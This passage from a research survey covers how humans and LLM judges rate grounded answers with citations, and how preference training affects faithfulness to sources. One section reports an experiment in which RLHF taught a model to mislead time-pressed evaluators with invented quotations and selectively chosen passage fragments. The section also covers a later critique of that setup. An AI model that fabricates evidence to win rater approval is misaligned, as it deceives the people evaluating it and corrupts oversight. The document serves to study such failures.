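Voters did respond to which sites an answer cited. With the number of citations held constant, links to technology sites, community blogs and social media were associated with wins, and links to Wikipedia with losses. In one comparison on a sports news question, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information. A reader can often recognize a site from its link, which takes much less effort than reading the page.

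Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, avoided part of the problem by varying the citations. They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers significantly more when citations were present, even random ones, so the presence of a citation probably does have an effect. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so doubt may have led to checking instead of the other way round. The experiment also measured trust, and people do not necessarily vote for the answer they trust more.

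### A reading test with a three-minute limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained to please raters. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model even then. For the reading task, they took questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

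After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model with PPO in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. The general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site that works like Search Arena but covers all kinds of requests. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question.

The team then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each evaluator saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's answer, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. Reading a 5,000-token passage in full probably takes about 15 minutes, so they had to skim or search.

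| Measure | General reward | Task-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | Little change | Little change |
| Answers evaluators approved | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers they approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. When the model had been trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 76% of evaluators under the general reward and 71% under the task-specific one, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

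The model had also invented evidence before this training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. After training, its invented quotations and statistics looked more authoritative, and it argued more consistently for one option. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. These fragments may be harder to catch than invented quotations, because an evaluator who searches for the words will find them in the passage.

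As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right option. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less. The model's arguments were often unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged the experiment in a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that neither reward model was given the passage during training. Each received only the question, the options and the model's answer, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate,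 this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the full passage to both the model and its judge. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer inputs, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the source accounts for most of the improvement. They did not rerun the task-specific reward or repeat the human evaluation, so the remaining wrong answers could still be more convincing than those from before training.

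Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the original team. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to simulate real raters, who cannot check a long document against every answer in limited time. They also say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long inputs and may have to shorten them.

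The reply is reasonable about the judge, since a reward model that never sees the source is an extreme version of a rater who never checks it. But a hurried rater does not limit what the model can read, and in most grounded tasks the model has the whole document. In the experiment, the model saw so little of the passage that it could rarely learn to be right, so persuasion was the main way to earn reward. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The experiment is better evidence about readers, who approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers when given three minutes and a long passage.

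### The cost of checking

Both sets of results make sense if checking an answer takes more effort than reading it. Answers on Search Arena had around six citations on average, so a voter who wanted to check both answers would have had to open about a dozen pages, for no reward. The 2023 audit's annotators, whose job was to check, spent about four minutes on each answer. In the reading test, three minutes is enough to look up a quotation or two but not to rule out that the rest of the passage says something different.

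Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one of them is unsupported. A rater checks one claim in five, so two of the ten, chosen at random, and assumes that the others are fine. The chance that the bad claim is among the two is 20%. The rater therefore gives the answer full marks for support 80% of the time and 0.9 the rest of the time:

$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$$

The true figure is 0.90. On average, the unsupported claim lowers the answer's support score by 0.02, a fifth of the proper 0.10. Under the invented reward from the library example, 4 × fluency + 2 × support, a rater who checks everything deducts 0.2 points for the claim. This rater deducts 0.04 on average, which a 0.01 increase in fluency offsets.

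Raters could instead reject any answer in which they catch an unsupported claim, and otherwise choose whichever answer reads better. If they catch the unsupported claim in a flawed answer 20% of the time, that answer still wins 80% of the time against a clumsier one that is fully supported. A reward model that fits those votes will score the flawed answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training then multiplies its odds against the supported answer by 16. Raters would have to check more than half the claims for the flawed answer to lose more often than it won.

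The bias comes from assuming that unchecked claims are supported. If the rater scored only the two claims they had checked, the answer would get 1.0 in 80% of cases and 0.5 in the other 20%, giving the correct average of 0.90. Single ratings would be noisy, but averaging many of them would reduce the noise. A developer who can't have more claims checked could therefore, in principle, still get an unbiased measure of support by asking raters to pick claims at random and mark only those.

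The same reasoning applies to citations. A voter who opens no pages, even one who cares about support, cannot tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, so both should affect the vote similarly, as they did on Search Arena. Neither study reports how many claims or sources the raters checked, so this explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly. It matters for training because Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their votes to build reward models, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations match their claims. A reward model trained on the votes alone could well learn to reward the presence of citations, whether or not they support the claims.

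### Experts and readers with help

If the problem is the effort of checking, experts should care more about support, since they may already know the cited paper or spot a claim that sounds wrong for the field. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. The site collected 20,832 votes, initially from 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, and researchers who saw the same pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

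| Feature of the answer | Search Arena, general public | SciArena, mostly researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, answers lost votes when their citations failed to support their claims, while the number of citations hardly mattered. An answer that scored one unit higher on unsupportive citations would win about 46% of votes against an otherwise equal one. This is the clearest evidence that human preferences can favour grounded answers, but the voters' expertise may not be the whole reason. Both models in a comparison worked from the same retrieved extracts, and the site converted their answers to a uniform plain-text format, so voters saw fewer differences in style. Zhao and colleagues also used a model, o4-mini,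 to label the citations, and they grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, which Search Arena kept separate.

The effect of citation count is less certain than the table suggests. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes, adjusting for length, content and how many different sources an answer drew on. After these adjustments, more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. The earlier analysis, on largely the same data, had found a small positive effect of citation count. Search Arena's 0.209 might also change with similar adjustments.

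Hou and colleagues also examined 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset, made by annotators with PhDs. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. An annotator can spot such a mismatch, for example a citation numbered 12 when the list stops at 11, without opening a source. The result shows that experts penalize errors that take little effort to find, which fits the explanation based on checking effort, but not that they read the cited papers. Length had about twice the effect, at 21.4 points in favour of the longer answer, and Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take shortcuts.

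Other votes on scientific answers, however, show that voters do not reliably ignore the number of citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) analyzed votes on literature reviews and found that answers with more citations consistently scored higher, and that a large difference in number was almost decisive. This preference is partly sensible, because a literature review should cover the literature and one with five references has probably missed a lot.

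Evidence about whether extra time helps readers judge answers is mostly indirect. The correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so readers can work out what a passage supports if they have long enough. But those people answered the questions themselves, without seeing a persuasive argument for the wrong option. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' time or skill.

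Hou and colleagues recommend both clear rules for judging citations and tools that show the key passages from each source, but they did not test either. Researchers could test highlighting directly by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of answers, highlighting the relevant source passages for only one group, and comparing how often each group chose the better-supported answer.

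## LLM judges: comparing answers to the same documents

A language model can read a long document in seconds, so as a judge it could check far more claims than a hurried human rater. Developers already use LLM judges to label preference pairs and to score answers during training. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as judges of answers written from documents. The best, OpenAI's o1, reliably picked the better answer in only 55% of pairs.

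A judge that prefers answer B about the library, the friendly list with an invented promise about fines, may do so because B is longer, because B reads better, or because the judge never compared the promise with the notice. Each cause needs a different test. To test for a preference for length, a researcher can show the judge two supported answers, one of them padded. To test for a preference for polish, the two supported answers should be equally long, with one better written. To test whether the judge checks support, the answers should match in length and style, and the notice should support only one of them. The causes also need different remedies, because a penalty on length would not correct a judge that overlooks the promise about fines.

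### Building the pairs

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers drawn from 1,537 contexts. In each pair, one answer is better on one of four criteria: the decision to answer or refuse, faithfulness, completeness, or conciseness.

Many pairs come from datasets in which people had already marked the errors in several models' answers to the same document. The team paired answers that differed clearly on one criterion. For the remaining pairs, they had a language model write or alter one of the answers. In one refusal pair, the question is how much lower New Hampshire's largest lake is than Lake Kanasatka. The passages give the location and size of both lakes but not their elevations. The better answer explains that the elevations are missing, while the worse one supplies two plausible elevations and concludes that the difference is about 6 feet.

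For some faithfulness pairs, the team asked the model for an answer that the context does not support but that could still be correct, so a judge that relies on general knowledge could accept it. For some completeness pairs, the model dropped the content of certain cited passages and expanded on others, which kept the length similar. For some conciseness pairs, it added direct quotations from the passages to an answer that was already complete.

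The criteria apply in a fixed order. A judge should first reject a wrong refusal or an invented answer to an unanswerable question. If both answers have substance, it should choose the more faithful one. Completeness matters only when they are equally faithful, and conciseness only when they are also equally complete. Xu and colleagues put faithfulness near the top because an answer with invented content cannot count as accurate, and they put conciseness last because an answer should not omit relevant information to be brief. Answer A therefore wins even if its prose is stiff, because this order doesn't let fluency or anything else make up for a loss of support, as a weighted sum like the one in the library example can.

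To see whether people rank answers the same way, the team looked at 411 pairs of summaries from the InstruSum dataset, where annotators had given each summary an overall score as well as separate marks. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, had less missing information in 89%, and had less irrelevant information in 74%. The 94% figure is high partly because 301 of the pairs were tied on factuality and every tie counts as agreement. The published numbers imply that people preferred the more factual summary in about 77% of the other 110 pairs, so the benchmark's order is stricter than human preference.

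### Judging each pair in both orders

LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Xu and colleagues therefore run every comparison twice and swap the answers the second time. A judge earns credit only if it picks the better answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The team calls this measure consistent accuracy. They also report how often a judge was right in at least one order, which makes it possible to separate two kinds of failure:

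| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.3% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 32.6% | 40.5% | 26.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

OffsetBias, a small model trained to judge, often changes its choice when the two answers swap places. When o1 errs, it usually picks the same wrong answer in both orders. Removing the effect of position would therefore help OffsetBias a great deal but o1 only a little.

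The table below gives consistent accuracy by criterion for o1, GPT-4o, and SFRJudge-70B (the best model trained specifically to judge). Lengths are average token counts.

| Criterion | Length of better / worse answer | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering when the passages allow it | 108 / 95 | 96.0% | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| Refusing when they do not | 64 / 63 | 48.4% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
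| Faithfulness, questions | 99 / 101 | 84.4% | 60.8% | 68.0% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 97 / 91 | 59.2% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Completeness, questions | 98 / 113 | 48.4% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 93 / 89 | 63.7% | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| Conciseness, questions | 116 / 281 | 15.3% | 44.7% | 12.9% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 77 / 118 | 27.0% | 36.1% | 22.5% |

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher. But at the end of 2025, GPT-5 still missed about a third of the ungrounded answers in the FACTS Grounding comparison.

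### Errors that length does not explain

In the faithfulness pairs, the better and worse answers have almost the same average length, so a preference for length cannot explain many of the errors. o1 was much less accurate on the summary pairs than on the question pairs. The summaries' source texts are about four times as long, and even the better summary can contain small errors, so the judge has to compare amounts of error. Style may have influenced some choices in the question pairs, because a model wrote many of the unfaithful answers while the faithful ones came from existing datasets. This is less likely for the summary pairs, which rely on human judgments of existing model outputs. Errors on the summary pairs are therefore good evidence that the judge failed to check whether the source text supported each summary.

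Xu and colleagues also ran MiniCheck-7B, a classifier that estimates whether a document supports a text. It scored 83.2% on the question pairs and 70.4% on the summaries. Comparing these scores directly with the judges' favors MiniCheck, because it rates each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect it and guessing would score 50%. When the team counted only the order in which o1 did better overall, o1 scored higher than MiniCheck on questions (90.0%) but lower on summaries (66.8%).

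Judges also struggled with unanswerable questions, where the correct refusal and the made-up answer were again about equally long. A judge that always preferred an answer to a refusal would score 100% on the answerable questions and 0% on the unanswerable ones, and SFRJudge-70B showed a weaker form of this bias. Xu and colleagues compared it with Llama-3.1-70B, the general model it came from. Training as a judge raised accuracy on answerable questions from 59.6% to 87.6% but lowered it on unanswerable ones from 48.0% to 32.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 43.2% to 22.0%. The team suspects that the training data contained few correct refusals, so the judges learned that a good response always attempts the task. The same training slightly raised faithfulness scores at both sizes.

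A judge can also make the correct choice for the wrong reason. The team had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices and decide whether each choice rested on the right criterion. Counting only the choices that did lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. The judges mostly used the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but often did not for completeness and conciseness.

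### Length responds to instructions

In the conciseness pairs, both answers are faithful and complete, so the judge should choose the shorter one. On the question pairs, o1 did so in both orders only 15.3% of the time, even though it was told that length should not affect the verdict. This suggests a preference for length, but many of the longer answers also contain added quotations from the passages, which a judge told to put faithfulness first might treat as extra evidence. On the summary pairs, which have no added quotations, o1 scored 27.0%, about what guessing would give. The bias towards length alone may therefore be weaker than the question pairs suggest.

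Xu and colleagues also found that judges did worse across the whole benchmark when the worse answer was at least 128 tokens longer. Many of those pairs are probably conciseness pairs, which have the largest differences in length, so the result doesn't show how much padding it would take to hide an unsupported claim.

A second set of instructions helps to separate the faults. Instead of explaining the full order of criteria, the team told judges to prioritize only the criterion on which the pair differed. Consistent accuracy changed as follows:

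| Judge | Conciseness, questions | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 15.3% → 64.3% | 84.4% → 85.2% | 59.2% → 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.4% → 82.4% | 72.0% → 69.6% | 50.4% → 51.2% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 44.7% → 85.9% | 60.8% → 55.6% | 54.8% → 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.7% → 90.6% | 58.0% → 53.2% | 48.4% → 43.2% |

Judges can choose the shorter answer when asked, so their preference for longer answers is largely a default that instructions can change. Telling them to look for faithfulness barely helped, and two of the four judges got worse. The difficulty seems to be finding unsupported claims rather than recognizing that they matter.

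Instructions about refusals can produce misleading gains. When the team told Selene-8B, another small judge, to focus on whether refusals were valid, its score on unanswerable questions rose from 26.4% to 88.4%, but its score on answerable questions fell from 74.4% to 8.4%. The judge had switched from favouring answers to favouring refusals, with little sign that it was using the passages more accurately.

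The team tried three other remedies: asking judges to decide whether each answer was faithful before comparing them, taking a majority vote over ten verdicts from the same judge, and combining three different judges. None of these reliably beat an ordinary verdict from the best single judge. Training in reasoning helped more. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 74.0% on faithfulness in questions, compared with 68.0% for the original, but both scored 48.4% on summaries.

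### Polish is harder to isolate

ContextualJudgeBench cannot measure a preference for polish because none of its pairs differ only in how well they read. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compares the verdicts of people and 12 LLM judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with separate verdicts on qualities that include naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. Ten of the judges favoured the longer answer more often than people did, which is evidence of a preference for length that does not depend on inserted quotations.

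Judges also favoured answers from models in their own family in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model, most strongly when rating naturalness and overall quality. They may simply find their own family's style more natural. Most of the tasks had no source document, so the results don't show how well judges check whether a document supports an answer.

Style can matter so much because people called the two answers equally truthful in 72.4% of comparisons, but equally natural in only 38.4%. In most of these pairs, even a judge who put truth first would have to decide on other grounds. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya (2025) found that evaluators relied less on surface qualities such as style when they had background information about the request. That background was not a source document, but the finding suggests that evaluators rely more on style when they have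 little other information.

### Why a judge needs the source

Some judges compare an answer only with a reference answer, without the document. Suppose the document is a library notice, the question is when old loans are due, and the reference answer is "31 May". The answer "four weeks after the library reopened" is correct, but the judge would need the notice to confirm this, because it gives the reopening date as 3 May. Another answer, "31 May, with no fine for late returns", matches the reference on the date, but the judge would need the notice to find that the claim about fines is unsupported.

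Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, scored answers with and without the source article. They were training a model to answer questions from memory about 265 articles in QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues had used. Each preference pair had the reference answer as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. One scoring method gave the judge only the question and the two answers. The other added the article and asked the judge to check the rejected answer against it. This second method also lowered the score if the answer shared few word sequences with the article.

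When the judge had the article, about 33% of the rejected answers scored below 0.5 and counted as wrong. Without the article, pairs below the same threshold made up only about 12% of the training text, as calculated from the published token counts. The two shares use different units, and the adjustment for shared wording explains some of the gap, but the difference is still consistent with a judge missing many errors when it lacks the source. If so, no improvement to the judge would fix the problem, because it would still have no evidence to check the answers against.

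The scores also showed that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. They differed from the chosen answers mainly in length, format and wording. On these pairs, standard DPO therefore trains the model away from correct answers because of their style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy is to reverse the preference in the pairs that differ only in style, so that the effect of style cancels across the dataset. If a share $p$ of the pairs contains a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight

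$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 1/3$, the weight is 1/2. The factual pairs then contribute 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 towards the chosen style, and the reversed pairs contribute 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 against it, so the two cancel. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is similar in every pair.

| Training | Accuracy on QuALITY questions |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% |
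| Standard DPO, original settings | 52.8% |
| Standard DPO, best settings | 56.5% |
| DPO corrected for length only | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% |

Correcting for length raised accuracy about one point above its starting level, and correcting for style as a whole raised it 1.9 points further, which suggests that length is only part of what DPO had learned. That 1.9-point gap is uncertain, because the best results for the style correction had a standard deviation of 1.75 points over three runs. The contrast was much larger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, where 85% of pairs differed only in style. Standard DPO lowered accuracy there from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the style-debiased version raised it to 98.2% in a single run. The models answered without documents, so the experiment shows how differences in style can distort preference training but is only indirect evidence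 about grounded answers.

### Training a reward model to use documents

A biased reward model can do more damage than a biased benchmark, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Xu and colleagues tested Skywork-RM-27B, a general reward model, with the documents in its input. It scores answers one at a time, so guessing would give 50%. It did reasonably well on faithfulness, with 77.6% on questions and 63.6% on summaries, but on unanswerable questions it scored the correct refusal higher only 20.8% of the time. Training against that reward would encourage a model to invent an answer when the documents do not contain one.

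In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) examined whether training on document-based pairs can correct such faults. They cite RAGferee, a 2025 project by Coman and colleagues in which reward models built to judge answers based on retrieved documents outperformed general-purpose judges. They trained on 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench and 940 pairs on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria.

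For the legal pairs, four models answered expert-written questions using sets of ten passages. Half of the sets included the passage with the answer, and the other half excluded it and everything else on its topic. A fifth model labelled the responses, and the team ranked them by criteria in an order of priority much like that of Xu and colleagues, but with legal correctness between faithfulness and completeness, and without conciseness.

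The team then trained Ministral-8B, a small open model, and scored each answer by the probability the model gave it. Guessing would again give 50%, so these figures can't be compared with consistent accuracy.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench, 373 pairs | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal test, 156 pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO also used the rejected ones. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours DPO, because the test checks whether the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and DPO directly widens that gap. They did not test whether the trained model writes more faithful answers itself.

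Most of the improvement on ContextualJudgeBench came from refusals and completeness. Accuracy rose from 30% to 78% on unanswerable questions and from 28% to 50% on completeness for questions. Accuracy on faithfulness rose from 74% to 80% for questions, a difference of about three pairs, and stayed at 56.8% for summaries. The training made the model much better at judging when to prefer a refusal but barely improved its ability to find unsupported claims within an answer.

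Unlike most LLM judges, the scoring method favors shorter answers. It multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each below one, so a longer answer usually has a lower total probability. Before training, Ministral-8B picked the more concise answer in 82% of question pairs but the more complete one in 28%. For the legal test, the team divided the log-probability by the number of tokens to reduce this bias.

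They also changed the legal pairs. The original refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens, compared with about 100 for the answers, so a model could learn to choose by length. Ministral-8B rewrote correct refusals as two or three sentences and replaced incorrect ones with confident answers from general knowledge. This removed the length clue, but a refusal in the rewritten data is nearly always the better answer, so a model can choose it without reading the passages. Before the rewriting, refusals decided 138 of the 156 test pairs, and faithfulness decided only 12. The score of 91.7% therefore probably overstates how well the model checks its sources.

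Training on other domains gives a fairer test. When Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B only on the general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, its accuracy on 280 legal pairs rose from 59.3% to 67.6%. Some of the skill evidently carried over to law, but adding the rewritten legal pairs raised accuracy much further, to 84.9%.

The team also tested the model trained on both datasets on US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it almost always preferred "yes" and got 0.3% of the "no" questions right. Afterwards it got 74.2% of those right but only 60.7% of the "yes" questions, so much of the gain came from correcting its bias towards "yes". On 117 bar exam questions, which call for more legal reasoning, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models given similar training gained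 less than 3 points on the housing questions and less than 1 point on the bar exam.

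## LLaMA-7B and later models: instruction training and use of the source

Training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at keeping to a source document. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023. The study used SFT, so preference optimization cannot have caused the loss it found. In later experiments, DPO sometimes weakened a model's use of its sources, sometimes strengthened it and sometimes barely changed it. Much of that variation probably comes from how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones.

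### Training in two orders

Wu and colleagues collected about 257,000 instructions with example answers from public datasets such as Dolly-15K and ShareGPT, and removed the examples that came with a source text. They also collected about 510,000 examples whose answers come from supplied passages: short and full-sentence answers to questions, and summaries of news stories.

In one design, they trained LLaMA-7B on the passage-based tasks and then on the instructions. In the other, they started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on ShareGPT conversations, and trained it on the passage-based tasks. In both designs, they compared the model before and after the later training stage.

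For the instruction score, GPT-4 rated answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 10, and the team rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so the score measures something closer to general quality than to rule compliance.

The faithfulness score depended on the task. A short answer scored 1 if it appeared word for word in the passages and 0 otherwise. For full-sentence answers and summaries, SummaC compared each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the source and kept the highest entailment score. This method can undervalue a sentence that correctly combines two parts of the source.

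When LLaMA-7B went through instruction training as the second stage, its instruction score rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness fell by a third on full-sentence answers and summaries, from 0.82 to 0.55, but relatively little on short answers. The prompts included an instruction not to add new information beyond the passages, so better instruction following alone should have made the model more faithful. Word overlap with human-written reference answers hardly changed on the full-sentence and summary tasks (0.34 to 0.32), so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed most of the loss.

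One of the test sources was a how-to article on drawing a spider's web. Before instruction training, the model's summary gave two of the steps. After training, its summary described the article as a simple tutorial and a great way to practise drawing, but gave no steps. It reads well enough, but praises the article instead of reporting its content.

In the reverse order, training on passages cut Vicuna-7B's instruction score by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. Its faithfulness rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on full-sentence answers and summaries and from 0.10 to 0.92 on short answers. Part of that gain came from learning the format, because Vicuna-7B did not follow the team's template at first. For example, a correct answer in a full sentence would score 0 on the short-answer test unless the passage contained the same sentence.

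Length might explain some of these results, since a longer answer has more room for unsupported claims. Answers in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 6 to 76 for the passage-based tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore separately rescored answers no longer than the human reference and answers more than 100 tokens longer than it. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and fell further among the long answers.

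For the reverse order, the control kept only answers whose length had changed little. The instruction score fell by 22.0% on these answers, compared with 36.8% without the filter, so length may account for about two fifths of the loss. Neither control sets the length directly, and the requests that still got short answers after instruction training may have been easier.

### Mixing the tasks, and RESET

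The simplest remedy is to train on both kinds of task at once. Wu and colleagues tried this on Vicuna-7B and then added a step called RESET (rejection sampling for continued self-instruction tuning).

| Training given to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, sentences and summaries | Faithfulness, short answers | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Passage-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
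| Both kinds of task, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Mixing training on the two skills recovered most of the lost instruction score and lowered faithfulness by only 0.02, so even a 7-billion-parameter model could learn both. The trade-off in the two-stage designs therefore looks largely like forgetting, in which a model loses some of one skill while it trains on the other for a whole stage.

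RESET starts from the mixed model. For 2,000 examples from each of four training datasets, the model writes several answers at different sampling settings, and automatic judges score them:

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2\,(I_{\text{instr}}\, s_{\text{instr}} + I_{\text{faith}}\, s_{\text{faith}})$$

Here $s_{\text{task}}$ is task performance, such as overlap with a reference answer, and $s_{\text{instr}}$ and $s_{\text{faith}}$ are the instruction and faithfulness scores. The switch $I_{\text{instr}}$ is 1 for instruction examples and 0 for passage-based ones, and $I_{\text{faith}}$ is the reverse. The team kept the best answer to each request and trained the model on these 8,000 answers for one more pass.

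RESET is close to preference optimization because judges choose among the model's own answers, but the model learns only from the winners. No answer can earn points for both general quality and faithfulness, so a friendly tone cannot make up for an invented claim, although it could under the reward in the library example. RESET also doesn't train the model on the harder case, where one answer has to be both appealing and faithful.

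RESET-S used only 2,000 examples, sampled twice as many answers for each, and replaced GPT-4 with ChatGPT as the instruction judge. Wu and colleagues credit its better results to higher-quality data, but because three things changed at once, it is hard to say which one helped. A larger uncertainty is that SummaC was used both to pick the training answers and to measure the outcome, so some of the gain could come from sentences that happen to suit SummaC, such as close copies of the source. RESET-S scored 0.95 on WikiSum, a set of how-to articles absent from training, which shows that the gain carries over to new texts, though it may not hold under a different measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest human evaluation.

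### A rise and fall in one training run

Wu and colleagues removed source texts from their instruction data, so the forgetting is not very surprising. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found a decline even when the instruction data included source texts. They trained Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them on knowledge conflicts repeatedly during training.

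The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about invented world events. Another set asked for a familiar phrase with a different ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" completed with "heavy". On average, Llama2-7B gave the answer from the context about 30% of the time before training, 60% near the peak, and 35% later in training. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Meanwhile, scores on standard benchmarks kept rising, including one for reading comprehension. Telling the model to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

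Removing training facts that overlapped with the test questions did not prevent the decline, and neither did keeping only training examples that came with a context. The team traces the decline to examples whose context repeats facts the model has already learned. For example, the model can answer from memory which instrument Einstein loved playing, even if a passage also mentions the violin, but it needs the passage to answer the same question about someone called Emmy.

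In standard training, an example pushes up the score of its correct answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. If $p$ starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.5 for Einstein, the pushes are 0.9 and 0.5, so the Emmy example dominates and the model learns to read the passage. Later, $p$ might be 0.98 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein. The pushes are then 0.02 and 0.2, so the model can improve most by strengthening its memory of Einstein. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. In full-sized models, remedies based on it, such as adding counterfactual examples, helped only partly, and mainly on tasks similar to the added examples.

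A model may also learn to give less weight to what the user supplies if few of its training examples depend on that context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that context-dependent examples were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined. Marking these examples with a special indicator during training improved performance on tasks that need the context.

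In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models that saw more context during SFT answered more accurately when the test passage supported the right answer, but generally did worse when the passage was wrong or missing. When the passage is wrong, an inaccurate answer may still be faithful to it.

### Base and instruction-tuned models in 2026

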